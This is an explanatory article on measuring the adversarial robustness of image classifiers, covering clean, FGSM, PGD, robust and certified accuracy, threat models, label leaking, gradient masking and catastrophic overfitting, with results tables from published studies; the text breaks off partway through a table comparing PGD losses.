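# Measuring the adversarial robustness of classifiers: clean, FGSM and PGD accuracy, and the limits of a single score

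## What clean, adversarial and robust accuracy mean

Adversarial robustness is the degree to which a machine-learning classifier keeps giving the right answer when somebody alters its input to make it fail. Most research on it concerns images, where a change too small for a person to notice can make a neural network mislabel a photograph it would otherwise label correctly. An input altered in this way, within stated limits, is an adversarial example. Researchers usually report robustness as two percentages, the classifier's accuracy on ordinary test images and its accuracy on the same images after a named attack has altered them. The attack is most often the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step, or projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small ones. The second percentage depends on the attack and its limits as much as on the classifier, so it needs more careful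 definition than the first.

### Classifier, loss and gradient

A classifier takes an input x, such as the list of pixel values in an image, and computes a score for each possible class. Its answer, f(x), is the class with the highest score.

The loss is a number for how badly those scores fit the true label y. The usual choice is the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the true class. With a probability of 0.9 on the right class the loss is about 0.1, and with a probability of 0.1 it is about 2.3. Training lowers the loss by adjusting the network's internal weights while the images stay as they are. An attacker does the reverse, leaving the weights alone and adjusting the image so that the loss goes up. Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, write the attacker's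 problem as:

maximise L(f(x + δ), y) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here δ is the change to the image, ‖δ‖ is its size, and ε is the perturbation budget, the largest size allowed.

To find a good δ, the attacker can use the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which lists how fast the loss rises as each pixel value rises. The attacker can then increase the loss by brightening pixels with positive entries and darkening those with negative ones. FGSM and PGD both use this gradient, which is easy to compute with the software that trains networks. However, the gradient only describes how the loss changes close to the current image, and increasing the loss doesn't always produce the wrong label the attacker wants. An attack can fail for either reason even when a harmful change exists.

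### Threat models and the usual budgets

A threat model is a set of stated assumptions about what the attacker wants, knows and may change, and it determines which attacks count as fair. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) treats the threat model as part of the defence, because a claim of robustness without one is often either impossible or trivial to refute. For example, an attacker with no limit on changes can always succeed by replacing a photograph of a cat with one of a dog.

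An attacker usually wants the classifier to give any wrong label. A targeted attacker wants one particular wrong label, which is harder to get. In some uses, only one kind of error matters. For example, a malware author wants malicious programs to be classified as harmless. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), classes all of these as evasion attacks, which alter a model's inputs after it has been trained.

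A white-box attacker knows the whole system, which for NIST includes the training data and the model's architecture. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system but may be able to send queries and see the answers. NIST considers black-box attacks the most practical and justifies the white-box assumption as a test against the worst case. Accuracy can differ greatly between the two. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, reported that one of their networks had 64% accuracy under black-box attacks and 46% under a white-box attack. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin and four co-authors, 2026), a draft revision of the NIST taxonomy open for comment until 18 December 2026, keeps the division into goals, capabilities and knowledge.

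The last part of the threat model, the allowed changes, needs a measure of size, and two are common. The ℓ∞ norm of a change is the largest change to any one pixel value. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to every value. Carlini and colleagues concede that real attackers need not respect a limit on either norm. They defend such limits on the grounds that a classifier that fails under small, well-defined changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic ones too, although withstanding the small changes does not show that it would withstand the realistic ones.

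Four settings recur throughout the literature.

| Dataset | Contents | Norm | Budget ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | handwritten digits, greyscale, 28 × 28 pixels | ℓ∞ | 0.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | colour photographs in ten classes, 32 × 32 pixels | ℓ∞ | 8/255 |
| CIFAR-10 | the same | ℓ2 | 0.5 |
| ImageNet | larger colour photographs in 1,000 classes | ℓ∞ | 4/255 |

The CIFAR-10 and ImageNet budgets are those of the public leaderboard introduced in *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020). *RobustBench* uses thresholds already established in the field, chosen so that no allowed change should alter an image's true label.

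The fractions come from the way computers store images. Each pixel of a colour image has a red, a green and a blue value, each a whole number from 0 to 255, which researchers divide by 255 to get a number between 0 and 1. A budget of 8/255, about 0.03, therefore lets each value move up or down by as many as eight steps. A red value of 120 may end anywhere from 112 to 128, and a red value of 3 anywhere from 0 to 11, since values can't go below 0. The difference is hard to see on a single pixel, but the attacker may change all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image at once, each in its own direction. Even with whole steps only, that leaves about 10^3780 possible altered images (17 options for each value), too many to check one by one.

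The ℓ2 budget of 0.5 limits the overall length of the change to an image, rather than the change to each value. On a CIFAR-10 image, it allows a change of a little over two steps to every value, or of 127 steps to a single value if the rest stay the same. Each CIFAR-10 budget allows some changes that the other rules out. Changing every value by eight steps stays within the ℓ∞ limit but has an ℓ2 length of about 1.7, well over the ℓ2 limit, while changing one value by 127 steps stays within the ℓ2 limit but is far outside the ℓ∞ limit.

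MNIST's ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, equal to 76 steps, is by far the largest in the table, but it is milder than its size suggests. Most pixels in a scanned digit are nearly black or nearly white. A black pixel at 0 can rise only to 0.3 and a white one at 1 can fall only to 0.7, so rounding every value to the nearer of 0 and 1 undoes the attack. *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (2018) found that the leading defence of its day did not do much better than this rounding. Researchers still use the setting. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) tested at both 0.1 and 0.3 in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*.

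### Four accuracies and their order

Let f be a classifier, x₁ to x_N be test inputs with true labels y₁ to y_N, and ε be the budget of the threat model. An attack A turns an input x into an altered input A(x).

Clean accuracy = share of i for which f(xᵢ) = yᵢ

Adversarial accuracy under A = share of i for which f(xᵢ) = yᵢ and f(A(xᵢ)) = yᵢ

Robust accuracy = share of i for which f(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ for every allowed δ

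Certified accuracy = share of i for which somebody has proved that f(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ for every allowed δ

All four accuracies are fractions of the same N inputs. An input that the classifier gets wrong unchanged counts as wrong in each of them, because "no change" is one of the allowed changes. Papers use the terms inconsistently, so a reader has to check whether a score covers every allowed change or only the ones an attack produced. Many papers label attack results "robust accuracy", and some use "adversarial accuracy" for the true value over all allowed changes.

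If the attack keeps to the budget, the four always stand in the same order:

certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ adversarial accuracy ≤ clean accuracy

The argument goes input by input. If a valid proof covers an input, no allowed change can fool the classifier there, so the input also counts towards robust accuracy. The change that A produced is one of the allowed changes, so it cannot fool the classifier either, and the input counts towards adversarial accuracy. Adversarial accuracy includes only inputs that the classifier got right before the attack, so the input also counts towards clean accuracy. The middle step fails if the attack exceeds the budget or uses another norm, because the change it produces is then not an allowed one, and adversarial accuracy can fall below robust accuracy. Carlini and colleagues therefore do not count such an attack as breaking the defence, though they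 think it is worth knowing about.

People want to know a network's robust accuracy, but for most networks nobody can compute it. The problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, as Croce and colleagues note, though it is feasible for small networks. In *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) turned the question of whether an adversarial example exists within the budget into an optimisation problem that a solver can answer exactly. They ran the solver over the MNIST test set for several small networks, which took roughly ten hours per network. The table gives their results, converted from error rates, for four networks of the same design, each at its own budget. The last column comes from an older, cruder method of proof.

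| Budget ε (ℓ∞) | Clean | PGD | Robust (exact) | Certified (older method) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 98.11% | 95.89% | 95.62% | 94.18% |
| 0.2 | 95.77% | 90.46% | 89.32% | 82.50% |
| 0.3 | 88.60% | 77.30% | 74.21% | 64.97% |
| 0.4 | 73.87% | 60.78% | 51.02% | 37.51% |

At a budget of 0.3, PGD accuracy overstated the network's robustness by about three percentage points. On a test set of 10,000 images, PGD failed to find an adversarial example for 309 images that had one. At 0.4, it overstated robustness by almost ten points. These were small networks on an easy task, and PGD was then among the strongest attacks available.

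A failed attack shows only that one search found no adversarial example. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal" because establishing it requires showing that no attack works. Random trials are nearly useless for this purpose. In their example, a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of catching a failure in a system that fails once in a billion cases. A directed attack is a much better search, but it can still miss. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) makes the same point about the strongest standard attacks, whose results remain upper bounds because more powerful attacks may still be undiscovered. A successful attack proves that the classifier fails on that input, since anyone can feed it the altered image and see the wrong label. A stronger attack can only lower the upper bound, bringing it closer to the true robust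 accuracy.

The lower bound can be loose, because failing to prove that an image is robust doesn't show that an adversarial example exists. Melis and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 that had a clean accuracy of 73.55% and kept 41.99% at 8/255 under AutoAttack, a standard suite of four attacks. Their verifier produced no conclusive result for any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds, so they put the network's certified accuracy at about zero. Its robust accuracy therefore lies somewhere between roughly 0% and 42%. A second network, trained with certification in mind, had lower clean and AutoAttack accuracy, at 53.69% and 36.69%, but its certified accuracy was 35.84%, so its robust accuracy is known to within one point. The first network may well be more robust, but nobody has shown that it is.

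### Adversarial accuracy and attack success rate

Many papers report an attack success rate in place of adversarial accuracy, and the two are not mirror images. The usual definition, which Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, set out in formulas, leaves aside the inputs that the classifier already got wrong. Attack success rate is the share of initially correct inputs that the attack turns into errors, which gives the identity:

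adversarial accuracy = clean accuracy × (1 − attack success rate)

Suppose a classifier labels 90 of 100 images correctly, and 45 of those 90 are still labeled correctly after an attack. Its adversarial accuracy is 45%. The attack made the classifier mislabel the other 45, so the attack's success rate is 45 out of 90, or 50%. Adversarial accuracy equals clean accuracy times one minus the success rate: 0.90 × (1 − 0.50) = 0.45. Subtracting the success rate from 100% would give 50%, which overstates the adversarial accuracy by five percentage points.

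Other definitions give different numbers for the same experiment. *Excitement Surfeited Turns to Errors* (2022) divides the number of inputs misclassified after the attack by the total number of inputs, which gives 55% here. Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *RobustBlack*, count every input whose predicted label changes, whether or not the original prediction was correct. This gives 45% to 55%, depending on how many of the ten initial errors change from one wrong label to another. They point out that their rate and robust accuracy add up to 100% only if the model's clean accuracy is perfect.

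Djilani and colleagues prefer the success rate because adversarial accuracy mixes a model's resistance to attack with its accuracy on clean images. For example, a second classifier that got 60 images right before the attack and 45 after it would have the same adversarial accuracy as the first, 45%, although the attack succeeded against it only half as often, in 25% of cases. But the success rate alone can be more misleading. A classifier that labels every image "cat" has an attack success rate of zero, yet it is right only 10% of the time on ten equally common classes. The success rate alone gives neither clean nor adversarial accuracy, though readers can calculate it from the two together.

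The difference in denominators also matters when someone uses an attack to check a certificate. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) runs such a check. By the order given above, adversarial accuracy cannot be lower than certified accuracy, so a lower value would mean a mistake somewhere. Suppose a faulty method certified 48 of the 100 images in the example. The adversarial accuracy of 45% would reveal the fault, but 100% minus the success rate, which is 50%, would not. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) compares certified accuracy with this second quantity and warns that the denominators differ. Its attack and certificate also use different norms, so it presents the comparison as a consistency check, not a proof.

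## 2013 to 2016: FGSM accuracy, a test with one gradient step

Research on adversarial examples in deep networks began with a slow search. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest change r, in the ℓ2 norm, that would make a network give a chosen wrong label. Nobody could solve that problem exactly for a deep network, so they minimised a weighted sum instead:

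c · |r| + loss(x + r, wrong label)

They did the minimising with L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimiser, and repeated the search with different values of c to find a small change that still produced the wrong label. They found one for every image they tried. For one small MNIST network, an average change of 0.058 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, reduced accuracy on the training images to 0%. Random noise about five times as large made the same network misclassify only 5% of them. The altered images also transferred, meaning that those built to fool one network often fooled others. For example, images built against a network with two layers of 200 units fooled one with two layers of 100 units 20.3% of the time.

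Szegedy and colleagues reported how large a change it took to make a network fail completely. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) proposed an attack that needs less computation, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It replaces the search for a adversarial change with one gradient calculation per image, and it suits the score now in common use, accuracy at a fixed budget.

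### The derivation

Close to an image x, the loss is roughly a linear function of the change δ:

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

Here g₁ to gₙ are the entries of the loss gradient, one for each pixel value. An ℓ∞ budget lets the attacker choose each δᵢ separately, anywhere between −ε and ε. The term gᵢδᵢ is largest when δᵢ has size ε and the same sign as gᵢ, which makes it ε|gᵢ|. Doing this for every pixel value gives the FGSM formula:

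x′ = x + ε · sign(gradient of L at x)

The predicted rise in the loss is ε times the sum of the |gᵢ|, which is the gradient's ℓ1 norm. This sum tends to grow with the number of pixels, while the largest change to any one pixel stays at ε. Goodfellow and colleagues used this to explain why adversarial examples exist. Even in a linear model, many changes too small to see can add up to a large change in the output. They argued that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear models, whereas earlier researchers had blamed extreme nonlinearity.

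The formula is exact for a linear classifier. Suppose the score is w·x + b and the true label y is +1 or −1. The margin, y(w·x + b), is positive when the classifier is right, and the usual loss rises as the margin falls. A change δ to the input changes the margin by y(w·δ). The lowest value of y(w·δ) within the budget is −ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. FGSM reaches this minimum because the sign of the loss gradient is −y·sign(w).

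A linear classifier has weights (2, −1, 0.5), and its margin on an example with true label +1 is 1.0. FGSM lowers the first input, raises the second and lowers the third, each by ε. At ε = 0.25, these changes reduce the margin by 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, or 0.875 in total, which leaves 0.125. The predicted label stays +1, as it would under any other change of at most 0.25 to each input. At ε = 0.3, the margin falls by 1.05 to −0.05 and the label flips. The threshold is the margin divided by the ℓ1 norm of the weights, which is 1.0 / 3.5, or about 0.286.

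FGSM accuracy therefore equals robust accuracy for a linear classifier. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% on clean images to 99% under FGSM at ε = 0.25.

There is no such guarantee for a deep network. If the loss curves between the original image and the end of the step, FGSM can miss a damaging change elsewhere within the budget, and the score does not show how often this happens.

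### Adversarial training on MNIST

Because the attack took so little compute, Goodfellow and colleagues could generate new adversarial examples at every step of training. They gave equal weight to the loss on clean images and the loss on FGSM images. They tested this on MNIST with ε = 0.25, using a maxout network, in which each unit outputs the largest of several linear functions. Without adversarial training, this kind of network misclassified 89.4% of FGSM images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. Adversarial training reduced the error rate to 17.9%.

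Clean error also fell, from 0.94% to 0.84%. A larger network averaged 0.782% over five runs, matching the best published result for networks that ignore the arrangement of pixels. A defence seemed able to cut adversarial errors by four fifths and improve clean accuracy too. Networks trained on two kinds of random noise of the same size still misclassified 86.2% and 90.4% of FGSM images, so the gain seemed to come from training on the most damaging directions.

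FGSM images computed on the original network fooled the adversarially trained network 19.6% of the time, slightly more often than images computed on the trained network itself. This is surprising because an attacker with the target's own gradients should normally do better than one using another network's.

### Label leaking

In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) used adversarial training on ImageNet with a large image classifier, Inception v3. When they trained and tested it with FGSM, the model classified attacked images more accurately than clean ones. They compared FGSM with a related attack, Step-LL, which takes one step towards the class the network considers least likely and does not use the true label.

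| Attack used in training and testing | Clean | ε = 2/255 | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 | ε = 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 76.6% | 86.2% | 87.6% | 88.7% | 87.0% |
| Step-LL | 77.3% | 72.8% | 73.1% | 73.4% | 72.0% |

The FGSM figures can exceed clean accuracy because they count every image the network classified correctly after the attack, including those it had misclassified before. At 8/255, the attack must have corrected the network's predictions for at least 12.1% of the 50,000 test images, or about 6,000.

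Kurakin and colleagues called this label leaking. The FGSM formula uses the true label to compute the gradient, so the pattern of raised and lowered pixels carries information about that label. One step produces a simple, predictable pattern, and a network that sees many such patterns in training can learn to infer the label from them. The effect disappeared with attacks that do not need the true label. It also disappeared with attacks of many steps, presumably because their patterns are more varied. Kurakin and colleagues also found label leaking in the 2014 MNIST classifier, but it affected only 79 labels out of 10,000 at ε = 0.3, too few to stand out among the classifier's errors.

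They advised against using FGSM with the true label to measure robustness, and suggested using the network's predicted label instead. That may not be enough, because *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports the same effect in networks whose training attack never used true labels. Its measurements suggest another cause, which is that for some small budgets a step along the sign of the gradient slightly lowers the loss. If so, the gradient no longer points towards harmful changes.

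### Attacks transferred from other networks

In the ImageNet experiments, a network trained on Step-LL kept 73.9% accuracy under that attack at 16/255, but only 1.5% under a version with many small steps, where an ordinary network scored 0.7%. Kurakin and colleagues were somewhat reassured that many-step adversarial examples seldom transferred between networks, because an attacker without access to the network would have to rely on one-step attacks, which the trained network seemed to resist.

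*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) tested that conclusion on the same adversarially trained network. The table gives error rates at a budget of 16/256.

| Attack | Ordinary Inception v3 | Trained on Step-LL |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0% | 22.0% |
| One step, using the network's own gradient | 69.6% | 26.6% |
| One step, transferred from Inception v4 | 43.8% | 36.3% |
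| Small random step, then one step using its own gradient | 80.0% | 64.8% |

The transferred attack is much weaker than the direct one against the ordinary network, as expected, but stronger against the trained network. The last row is worse for the defence. Using half the budget for a random move before computing the gradient raised the error rate from 26.6% to 64.8%, although the attack still used only one gradient and stayed within the same limit.

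The same reversal appeared with FGSM on MNIST, at ε = 0.3. In the most extreme case, a network trained on FGSM images misclassified 3.7% of images attacked through its own gradient and 29.3% of images attacked through another network's gradient. Tramèr and colleagues had trained it with predicted labels to prevent label leaking, so this was a different failure from label leaking. Three of their four main network designs showed the reversal. The fourth randomly dropped part of each input during training, which probably made the training attacks more varied.

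In their explanation, one-step adversarial training lowers the loss on the images that the attack produces. A network can achieve this either by resisting every change within the budget or by making the attack produce harmless changes, and we cannot tell which from the training loss alone.

Several measurements suggested that the one-step attack was making harmless changes to the images. Tramèr and colleagues compared the directions of the one-step attack and a many-step attack using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. The similarity fell from 0.13 on the ordinary network to 0.02 on the trained one. The gradient had grown on average, but the loss now curved so sharply near each image that the slope there was a poor guide to the loss further away. A small random step was enough to escape this misleading region. Images computed from the trained network's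 gradient were also weaker against ordinary networks, which suggests that the attack had become worse, not only that the target had become tougher. This is a case of gradient masking, in which a model's gradients become useless to an attack although adversarial examples still exist.

Adding the random step to the training attack did not solve the problem. An MNIST network trained that way reached over 90% accuracy against the randomised attack but only 18.0% against PGD with 20 steps.

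### Catastrophic overfitting

For several years, many researchers considered FGSM useless for training. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) showed in *Fast is better than free* that it could work, and described how it usually fails. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255 and tested them with a strong PGD attack with 50 steps and ten random starts.

| Training attack | Clean accuracy | PGD accuracy |
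|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the original image | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| FGSM from a random start, step 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| FGSM from a random start, step 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| FGSM from a random start, step 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| PGD with seven steps | 82.46% | 50.69% |

The random start here can fall anywhere within the perturbation budget, a wider range than Tramèr and colleagues used. FGSM training took about 12 minutes, compared with 69 for PGD training. Clean accuracy does not show which networks failed, and the network with the highest clean accuracy in the table has zero PGD accuracy.

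Wong and colleagues called the failure catastrophic overfitting because it happens suddenly. A network that has been gaining real robustness loses almost all of it within an epoch or two (an epoch is one pass through the training images). FGSM accuracy does not fall with it. In a run described in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021), FGSM accuracy jumped around epoch 13, on both training and test images, just as accuracy under ten-step PGD dropped. Someone tracking only FGSM accuracy would have thought the network was becoming more robust.

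Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, followed the collapse more closely by saving a CIFAR-10 network every 100 training batches. Between two checkpoints, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11% while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine similarity between the training attack and a PGD attack fell from 0.82 to 0.00, so the one-step attack was now changing images in a direction unrelated to the PGD attack's. A weak PGD attack with three steps of 2/255 each did not reveal the collapse, and accuracy under it rose to 86%.

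The cause of this collapse is less settled. Wong and colleagues blamed a lack of variety in the training examples. FGSM starts from the original image and changes nearly every value by exactly +ε or −ε, so the network can learn to resist those extremes and nothing in between. When they ran PGD on a collapsed network, it did tend to find changes between the two extremes. But a random start does not always prevent the collapse. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) argues that the real benefit of a random start is to help the network recover. In its experiments, FGSM training without a random start also succeeded if a few batches of PGD training followed each collapse.

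Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, found that random starts and other fast methods remained prone to the collapse. They traced it to poor gradient alignment, meaning that the gradient at an image disagrees with the gradient at a randomly chosen point nearby. When the two agree, the loss is close to linear within the budget and one step is a good attack, but the derivation of FGSM no longer applies when they disagree. GradAlign, which adds a penalty for disagreement to the training loss, prevented the collapse but made training slower. *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation* (2022) supports this account. It found that adding noise to the images also prevented the collapse, apparently by making the loss more linear rather than by providing more varied data.

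This explains why a one-step attack fails on a collapsed network, but not why training fails to repair the damage. Pan proposes that the network's weights drift in directions that barely change the training loss. Moving from a running average of the weights, which stayed robust, to the collapsed weights changed the training loss by at most 7.5% but removed 69% to 77% of the PGD accuracy. Pan's remedy is to reset the weights to that average whenever PGD accuracy on held-out images drops by more than eight points. Two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without resets and none of four collapsed with them, although Pan notes that four successes are compatible with a true collapse rate as high as 53%. The networks trained with resets averaged 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack, close to the 50.49% of a many-step method with the same kind of averaging. FGSM can therefore still be a good way to train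 a network, provided that the result is checked with a stronger attack.

### What FGSM accuracy is still good for

A low FGSM accuracy is reliable evidence that a classifier is not robust, and it is fast to compute. *Evasion Attacks* (Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer, 2026), a teaching study, tested an ordinary MNIST network with a clean accuracy of 98.63%. At ε = 0.15, its accuracy fell to 60.20% under FGSM and 32.47% under 20-step PGD. At ε = 0.20, it fell to 27.89% and 6.02%. One gradient per image was enough to show that the network was fragile, but FGSM understated the loss of accuracy. At ε = 0.02, the two attacks gave nearly the same accuracy, 97.67% and 97.58%, as expected when the steps are short enough for the linear approximation to hold.

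Hummel and colleagues use FGSM as a baseline and report PGD next to it. Eniolade (2026) relies on FGSM more heavily. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* asks AI agents to carry out a written security audit of models that predict breast cancer diagnoses or deaths in intensive care. FGSM is the audit's "primary gradient-based robustness test", and its result counts toward an overall security score. The agents fit a substitute model to approximate the gradients, then measure how well the audited model still ranks patients after the attack.

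This is a reasonable choice for the logistic regression models in the audit, because FGSM is exact for a linear model if the substitute gets the signs of the weights right. It is harder to justify for the hardened models, which were trained on FGSM examples. Eniolade reports that they resist FGSM better than the undefended models, but they could do so either because they are robust or because they only learned to defeat the one-step attack. The audit includes another attack that masked gradients would not stop, because it uses only the model's predicted labels. However, the audit reports how many steps that attack needs to change a prediction, not how many patients an attacker could get misclassified within the FGSM budget. Running PGD on the hardened models at the same budget would be a more direct check, and 20 steps would need only about 20 times as many gradient calculations.

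## 2016 to 2018: PGD accuracy, a test with many steps

FGSM computes the gradient once and uses the whole budget, ε, in a single step. An attacker who takes small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one can follow the loss as it curves. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) described a simple version of this attack, the basic iterative method, in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*. Each step moved every pixel value up or down by one on the 0 to 255 scale, following the sign of the gradient, and then clipped any value more than ε from the original. At a budget of 8 they took ten steps, enough for a pixel to change by the full 8. They mainly wanted to know whether adversarial images still work after being printed and photographed, and many did. They also compared the attacks on ImageNet. FGSM halved the accuracy of Inception v3 even at the smallest budgets, but raising the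 budget hardly strengthened the attack until it reached 32. The iterative method produced better adversarial images at every budget below 48.

In the same year, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner proposed another attack, whose loss is the highest score among the wrong classes minus the score of the true class. Unlike cross-entropy, this loss has a fixed threshold for misclassification, because it is positive exactly when a wrong class has the highest score. Croce and Hein (2020) point out in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* that the loss therefore relates directly to the classifier's decision.

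Mądry and colleagues made the many-step attack the usual test in 2017. They added a random starting point and used the method's name from optimisation, projected gradient descent (PGD), although the attack is a form of gradient ascent because it raises the loss.

### The algorithm

The attacker chooses a step size α, a number of steps and a number of restarts. For an ℓ∞ budget ε, the attack on one image goes as follows.

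1. Add a random number between −ε and ε to each pixel value.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image, and move each pixel value by α in the direction of the gradient's sign.
3. Project the result back into the allowed set. Any value more than ε from its original goes back to the nearest edge of its range, and any value below 0 or above 1 goes back to 0 or 1.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for the chosen number of steps.
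5. Start again from a new random point, for the chosen number of restarts.
6. Count the image as correct only if the classifier was right in every run.

Steps 2 and 3 together are:

next x = projection of (x + α · sign(gradient of L at x))

The sixth step keeps the worst result for each input. Suppose two runs each leave 50 of 100 images correctly classified, but only 40 images are classified correctly in both. The PGD accuracy is then 40%, rather than the 50% average of the two runs, because an attacker can try both runs on every image and use whichever works.

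### An example where FGSM fails

Suppose that only one direction of change matters, and that moving the image a distance δ along it gives the classifier a margin of

1 − 4.8δ(1 − δ)

The classifier is right while the margin is positive. The budget is ε = 1, so δ can be anything from −1 to 1.

At the original image, δ = 0, the margin is 1 and its slope is −4.8. FGSM therefore moves as far as it can in the positive direction, to δ = 1. Along the way the margin falls and then rises back to 1, whereas a linear margin would have reached −3.8. The attack fails, so the image counts as robust in FGSM accuracy.

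PGD here takes steps of 0.25 and, for simplicity, starts at the original image. The first step goes to δ = 0.25, where the margin is 0.1. The slope there is still negative, so the second step goes to δ = 0.5, where the margin is −0.2 and the classifier is wrong.

The step size matters, however. Every δ between about 0.30 and 0.70 fools this classifier, but PGD with steps of 0.75 would miss them all. Starting from δ = 0, it would move to 0.75, where the margin is 0.1 and the slope has changed sign, then back to 0, and keep alternating between those two points however many steps it took. A different starting point could help. From δ = −0.3, for example, the first step lands at 0.45, where the margin is about −0.19.

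### Training as a min-max problem

Mądry and colleagues used PGD for training as well as testing. They wrote the goal of robust training as a single formula, in which θ stands for the network's weights:

minimise over θ the average of [ the maximum of L(θ, x + δ, y) over all allowed δ ]

The attacker looks for the allowed change that gives the maximum loss inside the brackets, and the trainer adjusts the network to minimize that loss. If the maximum is small enough for some image, no allowed change can fool the network on it. FGSM training fits the same formula but estimates the inner maximum by treating the loss as linear. PGD gives a better estimate, but the true maximum may be higher, so a low loss on PGD images does not guarantee that every allowed change will fail to fool the network.

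To train the network, they ran PGD on each batch of images and then adjusted the weights to lower the loss on the altered images. Danskin's theorem, a standard result in optimisation, justifies this method when the attack finds the true maximum and the loss is smooth. Neither condition holds for these networks, but the loss on PGD images fell steadily during training, which they offered as practical evidence for the method.

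On MNIST they trained with 40 steps of 0.01 at a budget of 0.3, then tested the network with longer attacks and more restarts.

| Attack on the MNIST network | Steps | Restarts | Gradients per image | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0 | 98.8% |
| FGSM | 1 | – | 1 | 95.6% |
| PGD | 40 | 1 | 40 | 93.2% |
| PGD | 100 | 1 | 100 | 91.8% |
| PGD | 40 | 20 | 800 | 90.4% |
| PGD | 100 | 20 | 2,000 | 89.3% |

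The last attack produced an error rate of 10.7%, more than twice the 4.4% under FGSM. Accuracy varied by almost four percentage points even among the PGD results.

For CIFAR-10 they trained the same wide network in three ways and tested it at 8/255, with PGD steps of 2/255.

| Training images | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 95.2% | 32.7% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
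| FGSM | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 87.3% | 56.1% | 50.0% | 45.8% |

The FGSM-trained network has the highest FGSM accuracy in the table, higher even than its clean accuracy, but its PGD accuracy is zero. Mądry and colleagues attributed this to label leaking. They also cited an earlier defence, tested only with FGSM, that had a reported accuracy of 70% at a budget of 0.7. That figure cannot be the defence's robust accuracy, because an attacker who can change each value by more than 0.5 can turn every image the same uniform grey.

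The PGD-trained network kept 45.8% accuracy under the stronger attack, 20-step PGD, but its clean accuracy was about eight points lower than with standard training. A narrower network trained the same way did worse, with 79.4% clean accuracy and 43.7% under 20-step PGD. On MNIST, the smallest networks failed to learn under PGD training and assigned every image to one class.

### Is PGD the strongest attack that uses gradients?

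Mądry and colleagues called PGD a "universal" first-order adversary, meaning that no attack using only first derivatives of the loss should do much better. If so, a network that resists PGD resists all such attacks, which included nearly every practical method of the time. The researchers compared limiting the attacker to first derivatives with cryptography, where security proofs usually assume an attacker with limited computing power.

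The argument rests on an experiment in "Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks". For a handful of test images, the experiment started PGD from 100,000 random points within the budget and continued each run until the loss stopped rising. The runs ended about as far apart as random points would be, but their losses were very similar, with no extreme outliers. According to the paper, a higher maximum might exist, but other gradient methods are unlikely to find it if 100,000 PGD starts did not.

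This is good evidence about the networks they tested, but it has two gaps. First, similar losses do not imply the same label. When an image lies close to the boundary between two classes, a slightly higher loss can change the predicted label, which may be why 20 restarts lowered the MNIST accuracy from 93.2% to 90.4% despite the concentrated losses. Second, the experiment used only the cross-entropy loss. An attacker can run PGD on another loss and still need only first derivatives. Changing the loss made little difference on their own CIFAR-10 network, which had 46.8% accuracy under 30 steps on the Carlini–Wagner loss, but it made a very large difference on some later networks.

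### One name, many results

Croce and Hein ran PGD on dozens of published networks, with 100 steps and five restarts each. The table shows their results on three CIFAR-10 networks when they changed only the loss. The step size is ε/4, and the budget ε is 8/255 or very close to it.

| Network | Clean | PGD, cross-entropy | PGD, Carlini–Wagner loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, 2017 | 87.14% | 44.83% | 45.82% |
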